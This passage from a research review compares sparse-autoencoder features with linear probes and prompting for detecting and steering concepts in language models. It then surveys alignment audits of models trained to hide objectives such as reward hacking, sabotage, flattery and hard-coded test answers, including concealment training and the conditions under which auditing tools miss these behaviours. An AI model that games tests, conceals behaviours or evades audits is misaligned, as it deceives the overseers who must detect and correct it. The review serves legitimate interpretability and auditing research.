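SAE features were more helpful for finding faults in the datasets. One feature separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. On a standard grammar test, a feature for ungrammatical text often did not match the official labels. The majority vote of three language models differed from the official label in 25% of a sample of 1,000. On sentences with disputed labels, the feature did better than logistic regression trained on the original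 labels, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

Logistic regression could also reveal both faults, once the researchers looked at which other texts or tokens it scored highest. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that the SAE features made the faults considerably easier to find, partly because tools for browsing and describing features already existed.

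### Would a perfect dictionary have won?

One commenter on that post argued that an SAE might lose on these tasks even if it had found all of a model's concepts. The model may have no single concept for "front-page headline", in which case a probe has to combine many features that are only loosely related to it. The commenter also objected to using one layer for all the tasks. A concept might have its own feature at another layer, and a probe on raw activations can compensate for a badly chosen layer more easily than a probe limited to a few features. Someone replied that this did give the baselines some advantage, but doubted it made a big difference.

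Artificial data can remove the first of these problems, because the researcher can train a probe to detect exactly the features that generated the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for the 4,096 most common features in their benchmark. Logistic regression on the activations reached an average F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. A mismatch between human labels and the model's concepts can't explain that gap. But the probes learned from more than a million labelled activations, so the result doesn't show how well they would perform with only 20 labelled activations.

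### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more demanding test on a single concept. They wanted to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, even if the user disguised the request and the model complies. This differs from detecting refusal because the right label depends on the request, not the response.

They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safety training. Others contained harmful wording but made a harmless request, such as counting the words in a passage. The final test used different datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as finding synonyms for the words in a harmful text.

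A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and more than 0.999 on the final test. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 SAE features could fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the final test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

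Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have had less opportunity to learn accidental differences between the datasets. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or that the SAE may have missed or blurred the relevant ones. They also suggest that the SAE's dictionary may represent misleading patterns just as well as the concept itself, in which case restricting a probe to a few features wouldn't stop it from using the wrong ones.

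They found direct evidence that the SAE lost relevant information. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstructions of the activations had an AUC only about 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations. On the final test, the gap was 0.048, or 0.039 when the SAE was trained further on chat data. Neither an average reconstruction error nor a test on familiar prompts would have shown how much this loss mattered.

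Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, they noticed that an SAE feature that detected question marks was one of the best at separating the classes, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and done worse on the final test.

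The team decided to give basic research on SAEs lower priority. This test alone would not have changed its plans, but other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. The team kept SAEs as a tool and still expected them to help explore unexplained failures.

### Lost information and wrong names

An SAE calculates its feature values f(x) from the activation x. They therefore can't contain any information about a concept c that x lacks:

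I(c; f(x)) ≤ I(c; x),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The same holds for the reconstruction. With enough labelled data and a flexible enough classifier, the raw activation can't lose.

A simple classifier may still do better with the features, because the encoder can make information easier to use. Suppose x is a single number and the concept is present when x is above 1 or below −1. No single threshold on x separates these cases from the rest. But the sum of the features ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) is positive exactly when the concept is present.

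In practice this advantage seems to be small. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared logistic probes on eight text-classification tasks. Probes on SAE features and on raw activations both averaged 92.21 out of 100. Probes on features from a slower dictionary method, which solves for each activation's sparse coefficients separately instead of using an encoder, averaged 92.38.

A concept may also be spread over too many features for any one of them to be useful. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a physics model trained on neutrino data. A linear probe predicted errors in the reconstructed direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the validation tests for that task.

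A feature's automatic description can also be wrong. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, the best feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Another feature, described as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. It wasn't active on the French phrase at all, so its description was too broad.

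A good score doesn't show that a feature represents the concept either. The best feature for recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency had an AUC of 0.782, but its description was about strings of numbers in mathematical notation. The match may be accidental, like those between random features and concepts in Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

The researchers chose the SAE features for the 113 tasks by their activations, so wrong feature names can't explain why the SAE probes lost. Wrong names matter much more when researchers choose a feature by its name alone.

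### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares methods on both detection and steering. Its main version uses 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts come from automatic descriptions of SAE features, so each one has an SAE feature that supposedly represents it.

For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma supplied 72 ordinary responses. The labelled methods learned from these 144 examples. The detection test also included difficult negative examples, which used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

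In the steering test, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed its activations towards the concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how relevant it was to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from a later experiment with the same scoring. When they amplified an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. With ratings of 2, 2 and 1, the answer scored 1.5. When they amplified a "China" feature and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. That scored zero because the answer ignored the instruction.

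The table shows Wu and colleagues' averages over both models and layers. ReFT-r1, their own method, trains one direction to both detect and steer.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
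| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The detection results suggest that the SAEs did poorly largely because of their feature descriptions. Choosing features by labelled examples instead of by description raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a much better detector than the feature with the matching description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

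Better detection didn't lead to better steering. Features chosen with labels steered slightly worse than features whose descriptions matched the concept, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than both. Most of the steering methods that used labels did worse than the SAE.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench used the wrong features. A feature's description usually comes from texts that activate it, but a feature that detects something in the input may have little effect on the output.

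Their output score measures that effect without labelled examples. They first multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to produce its final logits, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find which of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculate

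P = (1 − r/V) p.

The output score is how much P increases when the feature is amplified. A feature active on the word "primary" had an output score close to zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature that promoted "hair" had an output score of 0.808, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Features in early layers mostly responded to the input, and most features with high output scores were in later layers.

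The table shows what happened when Arad and colleagues discarded AxBench features with low output scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

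At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over the original SAE result appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues used a different language model as the judge and a new sample of instructions, and did not rerun the other methods under those conditions. An easier test may therefore explain some of the reduced gap.

The filter also means that the SAE average covers only the concepts whose features passed, whereas the averages for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. A discarded feature is a failure for someone who needs to steer that concept, but it doesn't lower the SAE average.

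*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by measuring the steering score at every share of concepts kept. On 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, it compared the output-score filter with a newer method that also uses what activates each feature. By this measure, the newer method did 30.5% better than the output-score filter and 23.2% better than no filter, so the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. The model was smaller than the one in Arad and colleagues' AxBench test, so this doesn't directly contradict their result, but it suggests that the filter's benefit may not carry over to other models.

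Other studies also suggest that a feature's effect matters when choosing features for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its output, which improved steering in all three models tested, though least in the largest. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering. Features with directions similar to a probe's could work about as well, perhaps because the SAE had split one concept between them.

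### Choosing and naming features with labelled posts

Jørgensen and Hansen got better steering by replacing the automatic descriptions with names from labelled data. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the feature was active. They then looked for the tag that this share predicted best, using an F1 score adjusted for how common the tag was.

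They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, discarded features with low output scores, and used the best 50 feature-tag pairs from each forum. For several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, though below prompting. Removing the output score filter reduced performance only modestly.

The SAE learned these directions without tags, and the tags didn't change them. The success therefore shows that the dictionary already contained directions that could make the model write about particular topics, and that AxBench had underestimated the dictionary because it used poor descriptions of the features. Most features that were active on a topic could also make the model write about it.

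But finding those directions took a lot of supervision. Jørgensen and Hansen used the tags to choose among 131,000 features and to name the ones they chose. They also tuned the procedure based on how well the resulting features steered the model, though they held out one of the two layers and four of the forums.

The improvement came partly from better names and partly because the tags had picked out features that were easier to steer with. When Jørgensen and Hansen used the original descriptions instead, the features their procedure had selected still steered better than randomly chosen ones.

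The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to the SAE than it looks. AxBench trained LoRA on specified concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the 50 best matches from each forum and ignore any tag without a good feature. The tags were also easier concepts, since prompting scored higher with them than with AxBench's descriptions, and LoRA might have scored higher too. Easier tags don't fully explain the SAE's improvement, because it nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, which it had not done with the automatic descriptions.

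Jørgensen and Hansen didn't compute a difference in means from the same tagged posts, which would have shown whether the dictionary adds anything once a researcher has the labels. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same procedure, and they found that the judge made mistakes. Once, an "ornithology" feature made the model describe Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird, but the judge scored the answer zero on whether it included the concept.

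### What a probe reads and what drives the output

The linear probe's poor steering in AxBench has a simple possible explanation. Suppose an activation is

x = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1),

where s is the strength of the concept and n is the strength of something unrelated. The best probe direction is w = (1, −1), because w · x = (s + n) − n = s. It reads the concept perfectly by subtracting the unrelated part. But adding w to the activation raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1, since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1). Steering with the probe therefore disturbs something that the probe was designed to ignore. The direction to add is (1, 0), which a difference in means would find if n had the same average in both classes.

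A probe can also detect information that has little effect on the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied this by instructing Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true or false. A direction in the model's activations separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98, but removing it changed the model's answer on only 18.1% of statements.

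They then used an SAE to ask which parts of the direction had this effect. If w is the probe direction, f_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is its direction, then approximately

w · x ≈ Σ_i f_i (w · d_i).

One ranking used only the size of w · d_i, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. A second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

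The table shows the effect of removing 16 features chosen in different ways. The shift in the probe's score is relative to its original size.

| How the features were chosen | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
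| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most closely aligned with the probe had a large effect on the probe's score but a small one on the answer. This is mainly a problem with ranking by alignment alone, which ignores how strongly each feature activates. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took activations into account, removing 16 features had almost the same effect as removing the whole direction. The gradient ranking has the same weakness because it can favour features that are almost never active. Marks and colleagues' circuit method avoids this by multiplying the gradient by the activation.

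The labelled probe and the unlabelled dictionary worked well together. The probe supplied a direction with a real effect, the SAE divided it into features, and ablation showed which features mattered. But the results come mainly from one layer of one model, and the features don't amount to a mechanism for lying. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that ranked highly on both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The model didn't become more honest, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

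## Searches for behaviours nobody has named

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs often lose to simpler methods when researchers name the concept in advance, but argue that SAEs are powerful for finding unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. A researcher may know what surprise is, for example, without knowing that it predicts clicks.

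An SAE supplies thousands of candidate concepts, and the researcher can keep the ones that meet some criterion. Errors in a feature do less harm when it is used as a source of ideas than when it is used as a detector. Suppose a feature is active on only 60% of the headlines that express surprise. A detector based on it would miss the other 40%, but the researcher could still get the idea of testing surprise from it. A language model can then label every headline for surprise, and the researcher can check how the labels relate to clicks without using the SAE. This check catches bad suggestions, but it can't reveal a concept that the SAE's dictionary lacks.

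### Which headlines people click on

The main supporting case comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. Their method, HypotheSAEs, has three steps:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a single vector that summarises it, and train a TopK SAE with roughly a thousand features on the embeddings. This step uses no labels.
2. Fit a regression that predicts a target variable, such as clicks, from the features. An L1 penalty sets most of the coefficients to zero, and the researchers adjust it until the desired number of features remains.
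3. Have a language model write three descriptions of each remaining feature, and keep the one that best predicts the feature on 200 other texts.

Each description then serves as a hypothesis about the target. To justify this, Movva and colleagues define a separation score. If Z is 1 when a feature is active and Y is the target on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|,

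the difference in the average target between texts with and without the feature. Let Ẑ be 1 when a text contains the described concept. They prove that

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Z = 0], Pr[Ẑ = 0]),

where precision and recall measure how well the concept and the feature match. An accurate description of a predictive feature must therefore be predictive too.

The guarantee is weak for effects of realistic size. If precision and recall are both 0.9, and the feature and the concept each occur in 5% of texts, their separation scores can differ by up to about 0.105. Most of the significant hypotheses about headlines had separation scores between 0.09 and 0.16, so an error that large could remove most of the effect. The hypotheses therefore need to be tested directly on new texts.

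Movva and colleagues ran that test on three datasets, with 20 hypotheses per method on each. The table shows how many hypotheses significantly predicted the target when considered together, after a correction for 20 comparisons. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, NLParam names the neurons of a network trained to predict the target, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model for hypotheses based on labelled examples.

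| Method | Headlines (clicks) | Restaurant reviews (rating) | Speeches in Congress (party) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 of 60 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 of 60 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 of 60 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 of 60 |

Some of the hypotheses also added to earlier findings. In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 hypotheses were significant, and 28 remained so after accounting for 300 phrases that a well-known study had linked to one party or the other. Adding the 33 hypotheses to the phrases raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.74. The standard run on the speeches took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with about 15 hours and $70 for NLParam.

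These associations may not be causal. Headlines that mentioned photographs or images attracted more clicks, but two headlines for the same article can differ in several ways, so another difference may explain the extra clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step to let researchers account for other variables they choose.

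The texts can also be a model's own outputs, so the method can be used to study behaviour. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for differences between the responses of different models. One hypothesis was that Grok-4 asks users for more context or details more often than GPT-5 does, with a difference of 45.6 points. Nobody had to specify requests for missing input as a category beforehand. Other hypotheses concerned corrupted characters and ordinary punctuation, so someone still has to decide which differences matter. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a similar approach to find cues that distinguish AI-written text.

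In all of these examples, the researchers had a specific question and used a target variable (clicks, party or which model wrote the text) to pick out the relevant features. Someone who worries that a model may have a hidden behaviour, but does not know what it is or when it occurs, has no such variable. The evidence from text data therefore supports the claim that SAEs help to answer a specified question, but leaves open whether they help in a search without one.

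### A model with a hidden objective

Auditing games test the harder case, in which investigators aren't told what behaviour to look for. One group trains a model to have a concerning behaviour, and another group tries to find it. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave such a model to four teams. Its hidden objective was reward hacking, which means pursuing high scores in training instead of what the scores were supposed to encourage, and further training had taught it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

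Four teams are too few to show which tools led to success, and people cannot replay the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. The agents could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search its training data by meaning. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on their early ideas, and the rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings.

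Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to success. In one investigation, an agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the model. This is encouraging for unsupervised discovery, since the agent hadn't been looking for bottled water. But Anthropic developed and tested its agents on the same hidden-objective model, so the success rates may not carry over to other models. Outside auditors may also lack the large advantage of being able to search the training data.

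Ordinary conversation can uncover many hidden behaviours without either tool. Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviours, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. The benign models were a valuable control because an auditor who flagged every model would also have identified all three sabotaging models. However, the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

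### AuditBench

AuditBench, first released in February 2026, has 56 target models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another expresses scepticism about AI regulation when someone discusses specific legislation.

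Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents, which were fictional reports describing the behaviour in the model. When asked about the behaviour, the models trained on documents admitted to it on about 51% of prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. A further round of training taught the models to conceal it. The basic version used only examples of good concealment, while a stronger version also penalised confessions. Combining the two implanting methods with the two versions of concealment training for each of 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

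The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the implanted behaviour. Each of the 13 configurations was tried 16 times on each model. Allowing ten guesses makes the test generous, because wrong guesses carry no penalty and an experienced auditor might list flattery without examining the model.

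| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Best prompt-generating tool | 58.0% |
| Two other prompt-generating tools | 53.2% and 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The prompt-generating tools use a second language model to write many varied inputs, then run the target on all of them and return the results together. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target. The most useful tools that used the model's internals were activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, and a form of steering based on examples of confession. Each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

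The results varied widely across the four types of target. On models trained on documents with basic concealment, the five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment, the rate stayed at about 34%. On the two types with stronger concealment, the same tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone.

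The best prompt-generating tool had the same weakness more severely. It succeeded on more than 80% of attempts with models trained on documents. On the models trained on conversations with stronger concealment, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. Part of the 58.0% probably reflects leaked training text, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. Such leaks would not help find a behaviour that arose by accident, since the training data would contain no documents describing it.

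Sheshadri and colleagues also had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of investigations for behaviours other than the implanted ones. The scan found that some targets finished their answers and then wrote an imaginary reply from the user. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all of them from models with the stronger concealment training. The cause was a fault in that training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In this case, reading outputs was enough to find an unnamed behaviour, though the behaviour was common.

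### Surfacing evidence and recognising it

A tool can lead an investigator to a hidden behaviour only if the model represents something about the behaviour on the inputs the tool examines, the tool surfaces it in its output, and the investigator recognises what it means. If the first happened in 90% of cases, the second in 60% of those, and the third in 50% of the cases that remained, the tool would succeed 27% of the time. With the other rates unchanged, a tool that surfaced everything the model represented would succeed only 45% of the time.

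The SAE results include cases where all three happened and cases where the search broke down. On the model sceptical of AI regulation, in the version trained on documents with basic concealment, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. With the SAE it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight. (Activation oracles led to 14 successes on the same model and two of the prompt-generating tools to 15 each.)

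Another model hard-codes the expected answers when it can't solve a programming problem. The SAE returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. With the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, no tool that used activations helped. Either the model didn't represent the behaviour on the prompts used, or the tools failed to reveal it, and a success rate can't distinguish the two.

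A tool can surface evidence of a behaviour without the agent using it recognising the behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the "tool-to-agent gap". They measured surfacing separately by giving a language model the true behaviour and asking whether each of a tool's outputs would point an auditor towards it. Tools that did well on this measure often failed to help the agent. Some of the gap comes from the measure itself, because clues are much easier to spot when the behaviour is already known.

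The rest comes from how the agent worked. It often ignored useful tools, and it never used the plain text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it. It also followed false leads, such as the targets' confessions to faults they didn't have when steered towards honesty. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and many used those questions to follow up ideas from the reports. These agents succeeded more often on the model that defers to users (41 of 64 attempts, up from 17) but less often on the one that cares strongly about animal welfare (37, down from 60).

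Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might use the same evidence better. That would help with the programming example but not with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, where the tools apparently gave the agent no evidence of the behaviour.

### Whether 50 prompts gave SAEs a fair test

The SAE tool had no settings, so the agent couldn't choose the prompts. The tool ran the target on the same 50 general prompts each time and recorded the 50 most active features on each token at one layer. It then used a language model to discard features about syntax, as well as any tokens whose features had no common theme. The prompt-generating tools, by contrast, accepted a hint from the agent and could try up to 100 new inputs at a time.

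AuditBench therefore compares tools that differ in two ways. The SAE shows features instead of text, and it runs on fixed prompts instead of adaptive ones. A feature that represents Anthropic's researchers is unlikely to be active on a prompt that doesn't mention them. Running the SAE on the prompts produced by the prompt-generating tools would separate the two effects.

The prompts can't be the whole explanation, however, because the activation oracles used the same 50 prompts and did better. The dictionary may also be partly responsible. It came from SAEs trained on the original Llama model, before any behaviour was implanted, so it might lack a good direction for a behaviour that fine-tuning added.

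AuditBench also didn't rank features the way Peng and colleagues recommend. HypotheSAEs keeps features that predict a target variable, but AuditBench kept the most active ones, which may be the same in a chat model whether or not it has a hidden behaviour. Comparing each audited model's features with the original model's on the same prompts would have given a way to choose features without naming any behaviour, much as the crosscoder did for chat tuning. This comparison needs an earlier version of the model, which existed here but isn't always available to an auditor.

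AuditBench is a realistic test of a simple SAE tool given to an agent with no leads, and the tool does poorly. This result is much weaker evidence about what SAEs could find with better prompts and a better ranking.

### Ranking features by their part in a bad answer

A small amount of supervision can supply the criterion that an unsupervised search lacks. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied an OpenAI model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had also become misaligned on other subjects. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt.

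They wanted to know which SAE features made the misaligned answer more likely. Their SAEs typically have two million features, too many to ablate one at a time, so they estimated each effect from a gradient, as in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, but with the average activation as the baseline instead of zero. Let a be the activation on a token of the prompt, ā the average activation over many prompts, d_i the direction of feature i, and g the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to a. Moving the activation along d_i back to its average would raise the loss by approximately

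δ_i = −(g · d_i)((a − ā) · d_i).

A high score means the direction is unusually strong in the prompt and makes this answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the score over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the acceptable answer's score from the misaligned answer's. Both answers share a prompt, so the activations are identical and only the gradients differ. Suppose the activation is 3 units above average along a direction, and the gradient is −0.2 for the misaligned answer and 0.1 for the acceptable one. The scores are then 0.6 and −0.3, and the difference is 0.9.

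The researchers tested the 100 highest-ranked features by steering with them. More of these features could increase or reduce misalignment than in a comparison set, the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. The same was true in another case study, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't.

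The same feature ranked first in both studies. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature the researchers tested did. The texts that activated it most were political arguments, but steering with it produced aggressive and often violent rhetoric, so they named it the "provocative" feature. A description based only on the activating texts would have missed most of this effect.

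Nobody had suggested that the two behaviours shared a cause, so finding a common feature is a discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense. But the search required someone to have already noticed both behaviours and collected examples. It also started from features that were active on the prompts, which makes the result stronger than steering evidence alone. The gradient-based estimate is reliable only if the gradient stays roughly constant as the activation changes.

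### When the behaviour has a name but the trigger doesn't

Sometimes an auditor can describe a bad behaviour without knowing which prompts would produce it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case. The method trains the model on a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour but updates only a small random share of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less change to show it everywhere than a model without it.

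If e(p) is the rate or strength of the behaviour after training a share p of the parameters, they calculate

R = e(p) / e(1).

A model that scores 48 with 5% of its parameters trained and 80 with all of them trained has an R of 0.6. The trained share needs to be small enough to make learning difficult but large enough to make it possible, and shares between 3% and 25% usually worked.

Kane and colleagues' main test used five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a behaviour such as sycophancy or laziness that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the response. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish these models from controls without the behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, all five models learned their own behaviour faster than the controls did. When the researchers instead compared behaviours within each model, which required no control model, they identified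 the right behaviour in four of the five. The exception was laziness, which none of the models learned easily.

The method also separated seven AuditBench models from an ordinary Qwen3-14B, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. For the model sceptical of AI legislation, for instance, the examples dismissed internal safety checks. But Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviours clearly, so the result isn't a success rate for AuditBench as a whole.

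They found similar differences for behaviours that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of doing so. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Safety training could also explain this difference, because it discourages outbursts and drug advice and may make them harder for the model to learn. A test on Gemma 3 27B avoids this problem. With 5% of the parameters, the model learned to express distress, which it already does in long conversations, but it needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds.

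Kane and colleagues don't estimate how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger. An auditor could use it to check a long list of suspected behaviours, but would miss any behaviour that is neither on the list nor close to something on it.

### Steering without a target

In the least directed searches, researchers change a model in arbitrary ways and then observe what it does. The search that found the vectors for writing code, described earlier, worked this way. Another experiment trained 20 LoRA adapters on Qwen1.5-14B without specifying any behaviour. The training loss rewarded each adapter for moving the model's output probabilities away from the original ones. That loss alone produced gibberish, so an added term rewarded confident predictions.

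The researcher then averaged the difference in activations with and without each adapter to get a steering vector. A language model separately described how each adapter and its steering vector had changed the model's answers. The agreement between the two sets of descriptions ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86. Five of the 20 adapters yielded interpretable vectors that matched them well. One made the model ask follow-up questions, another made it preachy and a third made it more empathetic. The other two were less clear. One seemed to add a character to the conversation but produced alliteration and poetry when reversed, so it may have combined two unrelated directions.

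An adapter can produce an interesting behaviour that the vector taken from it doesn't reproduce. One adapter made the model rude in almost every answer, a change an auditor would want to know about, but its vector didn't reproduce the rudeness. A search that kept only adapters whose vectors reproduced their behaviour would have discarded it. The prompts also shaped what the search could find, because the researcher had written them to draw the model away from its usual assistant style.

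Rosser's gradient atoms summarise patterns in the training data, whereas these adapters were rewarded for any confident departure from normal output. A vector that makes the model preachy therefore shows that the model can be preachy, but not that it is ever preachy without steering. To find that out, an auditor would still have to look for preachiness in the model's ordinary answers, which is a search for a behaviour already named.
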